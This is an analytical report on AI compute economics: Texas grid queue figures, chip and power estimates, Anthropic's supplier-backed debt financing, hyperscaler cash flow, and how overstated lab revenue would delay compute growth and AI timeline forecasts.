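Multiplying data-center capacity by the hours in a year gives about twice the true electricity use. The world's data centers have about 120 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Running 120 GW at full power all year would use 1,051 TWh. Data centers used only 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Some of the gap comes from sites that opened later, but most of it exists because data centers rarely draw all the power their builders allowed for.

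### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a queue of requests from large electricity users. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott put it at about 474 GW, 90% of it for data centers, and ordered an audit. Utility Dive reports that this total was more than five times the grid's record demand. The data-center requests, about 427 GW, are three and a half times what the IEA expects the world to add by 2030.

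Duplicate requests explain part of the gap between the power requested and what is built. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt data center but doesn't know where it can get power soonest. It requests 625 megawatts at each of four sites, to leave room to expand. The queue grows by 2,500 megawatts, five times what the company intends to build. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as "phantom" loads from companies shopping around in this way. The IEA also finds that data centers often ask for larger connections than they need at first.

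Requesting a grid connection costs almost nothing compared with building a data center. A developer pays $14,000 for each connection study, according to Compute Law Blog, so four requests cost $56,000. A 500-megawatt site costs about $19 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Texas has proposed study fees of at least $300,000 for sites of that size, but four fees at that minimum would still total less than 0.01% of the construction cost.

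Other new rules may deter more developers. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, explains that a 2025 state law requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, prove they control a site, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. But a company that has filed for the same project in Texas and Ohio can still appear in both queues.

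The requests have already affected an official forecast. ERCOT's preliminary forecast of peak demand was about 368 GW, including more than 250 GW from large projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT's head, Pablo Vegas, said in April 2026 that he expected less growth than the forecast showed. The state's chief utility regulator said of the projected demand that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

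The requests totaled 498 GW by July 28. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) sorts them by how far they had progressed by that date. The categories show which projects qualify for Batch Zero, the first group that ERCOT will study together.

| Status of request | Gigawatts | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 274 | 55% |
| Qualifying study, but no technical model of the site | 20 | 4% |
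| Eligible, with yearly limits on power | 114 | 23% |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 25 | 5% |
| Eligible as base load, which the study takes as given | 65 | 13% |

More than half the queue had not completed the first serious step. Even the 65 GW of base load is a preliminary count of projects that qualify for the study, and developers may still abandon some of them.

### How much of the queue gets built

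Nobody has yet measured what share of the Texas requests developers eventually complete. The closest figures are in an April 2026 ERCOT report, which Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* summarizes. Of the 445.8 GW requested, 5.9 GW was in use and 3.2 GW had approval to connect but wasn't yet operating. Together they made up 2% of the total.

That 2% is too low to use as a completion rate, because most of the requests were new and many projects weren't due to open for years. A fairer comparison is with the 63 GW that was in the queue at the end of 2024. The 9.1 GW in use or approved sixteen months later equaled 14% of that total. Some of the queued projects will open later, so the final share could be higher.

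Another 17 projects, with 6.6 GW of eventual demand, had passed every step except final approval by August 2026, according to Utility Dive. They would take about five years to reach full power. Adding them to the 9.1 GW gives about 16 GW, or 3% of the July queue, which is a reasonable low case for Texas in the early 2030s. The 65 GW of base load, or 13% of the queue, can serve as the high case, since it would equal more than half of the data-center capacity the IEA expects the world to add by 2030.

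The state's audit may narrow that range. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that, as of December 3, ERCOT planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings a week later. Developers of 95% of the projects had answered its questions, but a developer can answer without having a customer. ERCOT will remove from Batch Zero any project that doesn't respond or fails verification, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The number of projects it removes will be more informative than the response rate.

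Outsiders may struggle to check the results. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six had indicated they might agree. A moratorium on data centers could also distort the completion rate. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. If she imposes it, developers will cancel or move projects that had real customers, and a forecaster shouldn't count those as false demand.

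### Physical checks, from the building site to the working chip

Satellite images are the earliest physical evidence, because they show land clearing and construction months or years before a site uses much power. The 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from less than 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if completed. The agency infers these capacities from what it can see, so they are estimates of how much power the buildings could support.

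Images can also show that work on planned projects hasn't started. In April 2026 the IEA found that only about a fifth of US projects to build on-site gas plants for data centers had begun clearing land or building. It expected 15 to 27 GW of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. By August, developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to US data centers. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a project, but a forecaster who assumed that all the planned plants would be built could overstate this source of power many times over.

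Permits show that a developer has gone further than filing a connection request, but permit counts also depend on what regulators do. Under an order from the governor, Texas's environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centers in September 2026 and resumed normal reviews on November 16. Anyone tracking demand through permits would have seen a collapse and then a recovery, both caused by the order.

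Power in use is better evidence that a site is operating. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating project at its highest power consumption to date. A new data center fills with servers gradually, so this figure can be well below its eventual demand. But adding up peaks that occurred at different times overstates how much power the sites draw at once.

Power also gives a rough estimate of computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.2 million. OpenAI's power capacity rose about ninefold over the two years while its computing capacity rose 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.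 Assuming that computing capacity grew only as fast as power would miss almost half of the increase.

Counting chips avoids that problem, but some of the chips sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 million to 16 million of them were operating. Epoch AI didn't count the operating chips but inferred the range from its sales estimates, assuming that chips start work one or two quarters after they are sold. A one-quarter delay gives 16 million, its estimate of all sales through September, and a two-quarter delay gives 12 million, its estimate through June.

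Installation accounts for some of the delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into paid service, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. The full delay can be longer, because a chipmaker may book a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before the finished server reaches a data center.

A forecaster who treats all 20 million chips as running overstates the compute stock by a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. If the stock triples each year, the forecast will be 2.4 to 5.6 months early. The error also changes with the delay. If the delay shrank from two quarters to one within a single quarter, two quarters' worth of chips would start running in that quarter. Operating compute would jump even if sales had not, and a forecaster could easily mistake the jump for faster growth in demand.

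### Converting spending into gigawatts

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 19 GW:

$725 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW = 19.1 GW

The true figure for the year must be lower, because some of the money buys assets unrelated to AI and some replaces old servers in existing buildings, which adds computing capacity but little new power capacity. Prices for memory and other parts may also have risen since Epoch AI published its cost estimate in May.

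Timing probably matters most, because companies pay for much of a data center before it opens. Suppose 80% of the $725 billion goes to new AI data centers, and companies pay half the cost of each site in the year it opens and half the year before. If they open 75% more capacity each year than the year before, then for every gigawatt opening in 2026 they also pay half the cost of 1.75 GW opening in 2027. At a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, spending in 2026 is $38 billion × (0.5 + 0.875), or about $52 billion, for each gigawatt opened that year.

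| Assumption | New capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|
| All spending buys AI capacity that opens in 2026 | 19 GW |
| 80% of spending goes to new AI data centers | 15 GW |
| Companies also pay half of each site's cost a year early | 11 GW |

The 80% and the even split are only illustrations, but they show that a forecaster could overstate a year's construction by 70% even if the spending figure is correct. Leases have the opposite effect. If a company rents a building and buys only the servers, the landlord pays part of the $38 billion, so the company's own spending covers more capacity. The ceiling therefore holds only for data centers that the four companies pay for in full.

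Sites tracked in the IEA's satellite data gained about 15 GW in the two years ending in September 2026. If they grew at a steady percentage rate, they added about 12 GW in the second year, close to the 11 GW in the table. But the tracked sites include other companies' data centers and omit some sites where the four companies are building. The comparison makes 19 GW look too high for 2026, although it is too rough to confirm the 11 GW figure.

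The conversion can also be tested on 2025, when worldwide spending on data centers was $565 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for at most 15 GW. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI compute tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million H100 equivalents. The capacity OpenAI added in 2025 held about a million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, and at that rate the chips sold would need 13 GW. The two results agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because Epoch AI estimates chip sales partly from financial reports.

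### Finished buildings and paying customers

Physical checks on data centers can correct a forecast of how much compute exists, but they help much less in predicting whether its owners can afford to keep adding more. A finished data center shows that someone paid to build it, not that customers will pay enough to use it. Telecom companies in the late 1990s also finished networks that stayed mostly unused. Even a site that draws full power may be training a model with investors' money or serving people who pay nothing.

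Rental prices are better evidence of whether customers want the computing capacity that companies have built. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. If companies had built far more than their customers wanted, owners of idle chips would have cut prices. The rise is more striking because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would normally lower the rent on older ones.

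Subsidized buyers can raise prices too. Suppose a cloud company has 100 chips, and customers who pay from their own earnings will rent 90 of them at $2 an hour. Then a lab funded by a chipmaker wants to rent 30. The cloud company can raise the price to $2.60 and still rent out every chip. If the chipmaker stopped funding the lab, 10 chips would sit idle even at $2. The 30% rise reflected a real shortage while the funding lasted, but it was a poor guide to what customers would pay without it.

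Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely causes of the increase in 2026, so it matters how they paid. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was well above its compute costs, so its customers' payments could cover the compute it bought. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is probably more than its revenue for the year, so investors, including some of its suppliers, were probably paying for part of the compute it rented.

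The price rise is fairly good evidence that compute was scarce in early 2026, and Anthropic's purchases of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter suggest that the shortage continued. The price rise is weaker evidence about later years. The 30% figure comes from a single source, and labs rent much of their compute under long contracts, so short-term rental prices may reflect a small part of the market. Higher memory costs could also have pushed up rents by making new chips more expensive. Rental prices would be better evidence of customers' demand if they stayed high after suppliers stopped funding their buyers.

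## Testing whether spending on training compute can keep growing

A lab can keep enlarging its training runs only while someone pays for more chips. So far, customers, investors, lenders and suppliers have each paid part of the bill. The effect of overstated revenue on a lab's compute depends on how much of the bill customers pay and whether the others keep paying once they learn the true figure.

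### How Epoch AI's forecasts treat money

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
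| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The study didn't analyse in depth whether anyone would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars this requires, so an error in a lab's revenue can't change its result directly. Such an error could change it indirectly, because the study bases its estimates of chip and power supply partly on manufacturers' and utilities' expansion plans, which depend on the demand those companies expect.

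Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does consider funding, using the affordability argument described earlier. It estimates that the largest training clusters of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, and that labs' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before then. Revenue had been tripling each year, while the cost of training a frontier model had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The paper treats investors' willingness to pay as a key uncertainty.

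That argument can hold even if the revenue figures are substantially inflated. If OpenAI's revenue triples each year from its June 2025 run rate of $10 billion, it reaches $200 billion in early 2028, and a constant 25% overstatement would delay that by 2.4 months. An overstatement that grows over time would matter more, but it would have to reach 44% within two years to reduce true revenue growth from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

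Revenue has since grown faster than the argument required, but labs now sign contracts for far more compute than a year's revenue would buy, and other companies borrow to build it. Forecasters now have to ask whether revenue will be large enough by 2030 and also who will pay for the chips before that revenue comes in.

### A lab's compute budget

What a lab can spend on compute in a year is:

compute budget = revenue − other costs + new equity + new debt + cash drawn from reserves

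A chipmaker can add to a lab's budget by buying its shares, which counts as equity, or by lending to it, which counts as debt. A guarantee from the chipmaker adds no cash, but it can persuade a bank to lend to a company that buys the chips and rents them to the lab. That company owes the debt, and the lab's budget already includes the rent, so adding the loan to that budget would count the same chips twice.

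Anthropic's compute cost was about 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. These ratios leave out salaries, partner fees and other costs, which revenue also has to cover. These other costs can be calculated from the operating losses that Hindustan Times reports from the filing. Revenue plus the operating loss equals total operating costs, and subtracting compute leaves the other costs.

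| Period | Revenue | Other operating costs | Left for compute | Compute cost | Share that customers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 10% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $9.0 billion | 92% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $7.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.8 billion | 94% |

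Investors paid for about nine-tenths of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025, and a year later customers paid for about that share. The third-quarter costs include a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, customers would have covered 115% of the quarter's compute bill.

Anthropic's third-quarter compute cost was $9.8 billion, though one press report could be read as putting it higher. Khaleej Times writes that Anthropic "incurred an additional $5 billion" in computing costs. If that came on top of the $9.8 billion, the total would be $14.8 billion, or 87% of revenue. The nine-month figures rule this out. Financial Express reports that compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period of 2025.

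$14.4 billion ÷ 3.29 = $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025

$4.4 billion + $14.4 billion = $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026

$18.8 billion − $8.95 billion in the first half = $9.8 billion in the third quarter

The nine-month total covers all compute, so the $9.8 billion already includes the short-term capacity.

Anthropic also raised more than $90 billion in equity from institutional investors in 2026 before its listing, according to SiliconANGLE. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the listing and a private share sale would bring in another $104.8 billion after fees.

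Seven suppliers agreed to buy the $26 billion of shares in the private sale. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. Google's and AMD's purchases count toward investments they had already promised, so at most $13.5 billion of the total is new support. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends $26 billion on compute in eight months, so the suppliers could get the whole amount back as sales within a year, although Anthropic may spend the money on other things.

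With the new money, Anthropic has about $251 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, customers' payments would leave $37 billion to $45 billion a year for compute, depending on whether the donation charge recurs. Over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, that money and the $251 billion would total between $410 billion and $440 billion.

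So Anthropic could almost meet its commitments to 2030 without growth, but would have nothing left for extra capacity. The amount it must pay is probably lower, because $213.8 billion of its total commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits.

### The debt behind Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study to test whether a shortage of financing would slow the growth of compute. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to that plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying heavily on future growth.

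The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt doesn't grow much faster than the hardware that secures it.

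| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders are repaid only after the others. The 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B therefore reflects both Broadcom's promise and the order of repayment, and Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the promise's value.

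The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% interest adds little to the rent. On a five-year loan repaid in equal yearly amounts, each dollar borrowed costs 23.6 cents a year at the lower rate and 25.4 cents at the higher one, or 8% more. If lenders would supply the whole $34.5 billion at 8.5%, Anthropic could manage without Broadcom. But only 13% of the money came on those terms, and we can't tell from the deal whether lenders would have supplied the other 87% at any rate Anthropic would accept.

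Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a data-center operator, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, one of the projects, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest on $3.2 billion. Epoch AI thinks that rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

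Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic didn't need the full cost in advance because its promise to pay rent, backed by a supplier, attracted outside financing. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028.

At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of chip debt. A successful $35 billion deal is fairly weak evidence that lenders will supply 20 times as much. Anthropic was also a favourable test case, since its annualized revenue rose about fivefold within months of the end of 2025. A lab that had missed its forecasts might have found the second loan much harder to get than the first.

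### When the guarantor is also the seller

Epoch AI's conclusion depends on suppliers' willingness to back the debt, and critics regard that backing as another form of circular financing. Broadcom profits when Anthropic leases equipment containing Broadcom chips, and takes on risk to make the lease possible. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom has also guaranteed up to about $43 billion of the second, $63 billion deal and agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes as rent.

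Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $115 billion, including its $1 billion share purchase and its promise on the first deal. The separate limits wouldn't all peak at once, but they would all become a problem if Anthropic couldn't pay. Broadcom would then lose a large customer just as it had to compensate the lenders. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer companies are set up to use them.

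The convertible notes also tie Anthropic's financing costs to its revenue. They normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Overoptimistic revenue forecasts could therefore make Anthropic's compute more expensive when it has less revenue than expected to pay for it.

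Capacity reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, so Google is a supplier, a guarantor and a shareholder. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders but concentrate it in the financial system.

In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, Zitron goes further and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for compute only because the cloud companies subsidize them. His estimates for Anthropic were much too high. He put its compute spending in the first quarter of 2026 at $9 billion or more. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies compute costs of $5.6 billion for that quarter and only $3.4 billion for the first.

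Zitron also quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warning that disappointing returns could cause a "sudden pullback in financing". This could happen even if Anthropic's customers now cover its costs, because lenders might react to trouble at another lab or cloud company. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about its suppliers' financing also covers credit support, such as Broadcom's guarantees.

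Some evidence suggests that lenders are becoming less dependent on suppliers' promises. Broadcom's maximum exposure was 84% of the debt in the first deal and about 68% of the financing in the second, although the second was almost twice as large. The terms also differ in other ways, so two deals don't establish a trend. For now, Epoch AI's conclusion is reasonable as long as suppliers are able and willing to keep lending their credit.

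### Cloud companies' cash

Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies would soon spend more than their operating cash flow if current trends continued. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) expects this a quarter earlier.

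Epoch AI counts only cash purchases of property and equipment, so its comparison leaves out much of what these companies lease. The margin between operating cash flow and capital spending can also shrink quickly. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

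A company can keep building after its spending exceeds its cash flow. The five remain profitable, and FactSet (2026) finds that they are turning increasingly to debt, share sales and leases. But the outside funding they need could grow very quickly. Suppose spending and cash flow were equal at $750 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, the annual gap would be about $350 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and $1 trillion by the third quarter of 2028.

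Analysts expect a smaller gap. In figures compiled by Reuters, the five companies' yearly capital spending rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, compared with roughly $340 billion of extra cash coming in. If outside money ran out, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the amount of compute added annually would then grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The total stock of compute would still grow, but labs would find it harder to expand without taking chips from someone else.

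### Room to take a larger share

The labs have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued and Anthropic matched OpenAI's, a combined share of 20% would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

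The labs would probably become unable to increase their share of the world's compute before that, because Google, Meta and others also want more chips. The labs' compute could then grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Even without that acceleration, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips every year.

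If revenue is overstated, the labs would reach this limit later. If they could afford only 3.5-fold growth, doubling their share would take four and a half years. A forecaster who lowers a lab's growth because its revenue is doubtful should therefore also set a later date for reaching the limit, or the forecast will count the slowdown twice.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI has also argued that projects slow down as they get larger, because investors have to wait longer to see whether each one pays off. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and deploying it.

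| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about six months |
| A new data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

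OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion at the time and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect on lead times might be only half as large.

Investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's lenders committed their money before most of the equipment existed. This may have postponed the slowdown, but it also makes errors more expensive. If capacity takes three years to arrive, investors who trust an inflated growth rate can place three years of orders before the first is delivered and they can see their mistake. Much of that capacity would still arrive after they had corrected the growth rate.

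### Protecting the largest training run

All these limits apply to a lab's total compute, so a lab can keep its training runs growing faster than that total for a while by cutting other uses. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's AI compute while it runs. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have taken roughly a fifth of its compute.

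Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a company could devote as much as 80% of its AI power to training at the start of a large run. A lab whose total compute doubles each year could therefore quadruple its training compute each year for two years, by raising training's share from 20% to 40% and then to 80%. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as total compute. In Epoch AI's lead-time analysis, reallocation similarly allows another one or two years of fivefold growth in training compute.

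Anthropic's accounts show that taking compute away from paying customers would be expensive. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving those customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The $2.4 billion spent on serving supported $16.3 billion of revenue, so each dollar of compute taken from paying customers would cost the lab almost $7 in sales on average.

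A lab short of money would probably cut experiments first. Its largest training run could then stay on trend for a year or two, but its researchers would have less compute for finding better algorithms. A forecaster who looks only at the largest run would miss that part of the slowdown.

### Three cases to 2030

The following cases show how an overstatement might affect a lab about the size of Anthropic. They are illustrations and not predictions, and they use these assumptions:

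- The lab reports $50 billion of revenue in 2026 and spends $30 billion on compute.
- Reported revenue doubles in 2027 and then grows 50% a year, reaching $338 billion in 2030.
- In the accurate case, compute takes 60% of revenue and other costs take 40%.
- A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.
- In the overstated cases, the reported figure is 25% too high every year, so true revenue is 80% of it. Other costs don't fall.
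- A quarter of the lab's compute depends on suppliers' money or guarantees. Broadcom's leases make up 18% of Anthropic's commitments, and suppliers bought 24% of the shares sold around its listing.
- In the third case, suppliers withdraw during 2027 and that quarter of the compute is missing from 2028 on. Nobody replaces it, but other lenders stay.
- The lab has no reserves, and raises no new equity to fill a gap.
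- Power, chip supply and other buyers impose no further limit, and training runs don't get longer.

In the second case, reported revenue of $100 billion in 2027 is actually $80 billion. Other costs still take $40 billion, which leaves $40 billion for compute instead of $60 billion. A one-fifth drop in revenue therefore cuts the compute budget by a third. In the third case, the lab also loses a quarter of its remaining compute from 2028, which leaves half of what it would have had if the reported revenue had been accurate.

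| Result in 2030 | Revenue accurate | Overstated by 25% | Overstated, supplier funding withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| True revenue | $338 billion | $270 billion | $270 billion |
| Spending on compute | $203 billion | $135 billion | $101 billion |
| Total compute, compared with 2026 | 19 times | 13 times | 10 times |
| Delay from the accurate case | none | 7 months | about 12 months |
| Largest training run at a constant share of compute | 19 times | 13 times | 10 times |
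| Largest training run if its share rises from 20% to 80% | 77 times | 51 times | 39 times |

The seven-month delay is longer than the earlier formulas give for a constant 25% overstatement because those formulas leave out costs that stay the same when revenue falls. Partner fees would fall along with sales, so the true delay would be somewhat shorter.

Reserves would change the results more. The second case leaves a gap of about $162 billion between 2027 and 2030. Anthropic's $251 billion could fill that gap with no delay if the company hadn't already spent the money on faster growth.

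In the third case, the lab could use its reserves to buy the missing equipment outright. Each $1 of yearly rent corresponds to about $4.20 of equipment on the terms of the first Broadcom deal, so replacing the $51 billion of supplier-backed rent in 2030 would take about $215 billion. The lab would save $107 billion of rent from 2028 to 2030 but would still have to cover the $162 billion gap, so it would need about $270 billion in total, slightly more than Anthropic has. OpenAI depends more on new money, so the results without reserves may describe it better.

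None of the cases keeps up with the historical trend, in which training compute quadruples every year and so grows 256-fold in four years. Even if the reported revenue is accurate and the lab devotes 80% of its compute to training, its training compute would grow 77-fold, or about threefold a year. To stay on trend, the lab would have to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2030 with that reallocation, or $2.7 trillion without it.

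That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly chips improve. OpenAI's plans for 2026 fit the 30% assumption, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI to get roughly four times the compute by tripling its spending. But in the year to mid-2025, OpenAI's spending grew only 2.2-fold while its compute was growing about fourfold a year, which implies that compute per dollar improved by about 80%. At that rate, the accurate case gives 71 times the total compute by 2030 and could keep training on trend through reallocation. The spending and compute figures don't cover exactly the same dates, so 80% is probably too high, but a forecaster should test the 30% assumption before worrying about a 25% error in revenue.

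### Signs from the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's listing came at a bad time for its suppliers. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, fell 4.4% in the week before trading began, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Nvidia's shares fell for a fifth day despite the company reporting better earnings than investors expected. Khaleej Times attributes the pressure on chipmakers and cloud companies to high valuations, rising infrastructure costs and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang.

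Investors still ordered almost seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available. The company sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $97 on the first day. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people had discussed months earlier but more than the $1.1 trillion some on Wall Street had suggested during the sell-off.

The listing makes the third case less likely for Anthropic over the next year or two, because about three-quarters of the money came from investors who don't sell it chips or computing time. Anthropic said the proceeds could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding. But its later computing capacity still depends on companies whose shares were falling, and a weaker Broadcom or Google could offer lenders less protection.

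Forecasters can watch the terms of new chip leases for signs that lenders are losing confidence in the labs' ability to pay. Lenders accepted 8.5% on the part of the first deal that Broadcom didn't back. It would be a warning sign if they started to demand much more, or insisted that suppliers cover a larger part of each loan. Those changes would probably appear a year or more before any shortage of compute, since equipment from deals already signed would keep arriving.

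## Carrying the correction into AI timelines

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as being able to replace a lab's programmers. Forecasters can derive that date from revenue by relating revenue directly to capability, by projecting revenue forward until it rivals the world economy, or by estimating how much compute the money buys and what AI can do with that compute. Each method also depends on a guess about how revenue or compute relates to capability, and an error in that guess can move the date further than an inflated revenue figure would.

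### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when a lab will have an Automated Coder. It defines this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to estimate the date from time horizons, the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two more methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

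The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating the ECI to the annualized revenue of the leading model developer, leaving out chipmakers such as Nvidia. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder, and find the score at which the curve reaches that level:

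score needed = current score + 15 × log₁₀(revenue needed ÷ current revenue)

In the group's model, the current score is 161 and rises 15 points a year. If an Automated Coder corresponds to ten times today's revenue, it requires a score of 176, which is a year away at that rate.

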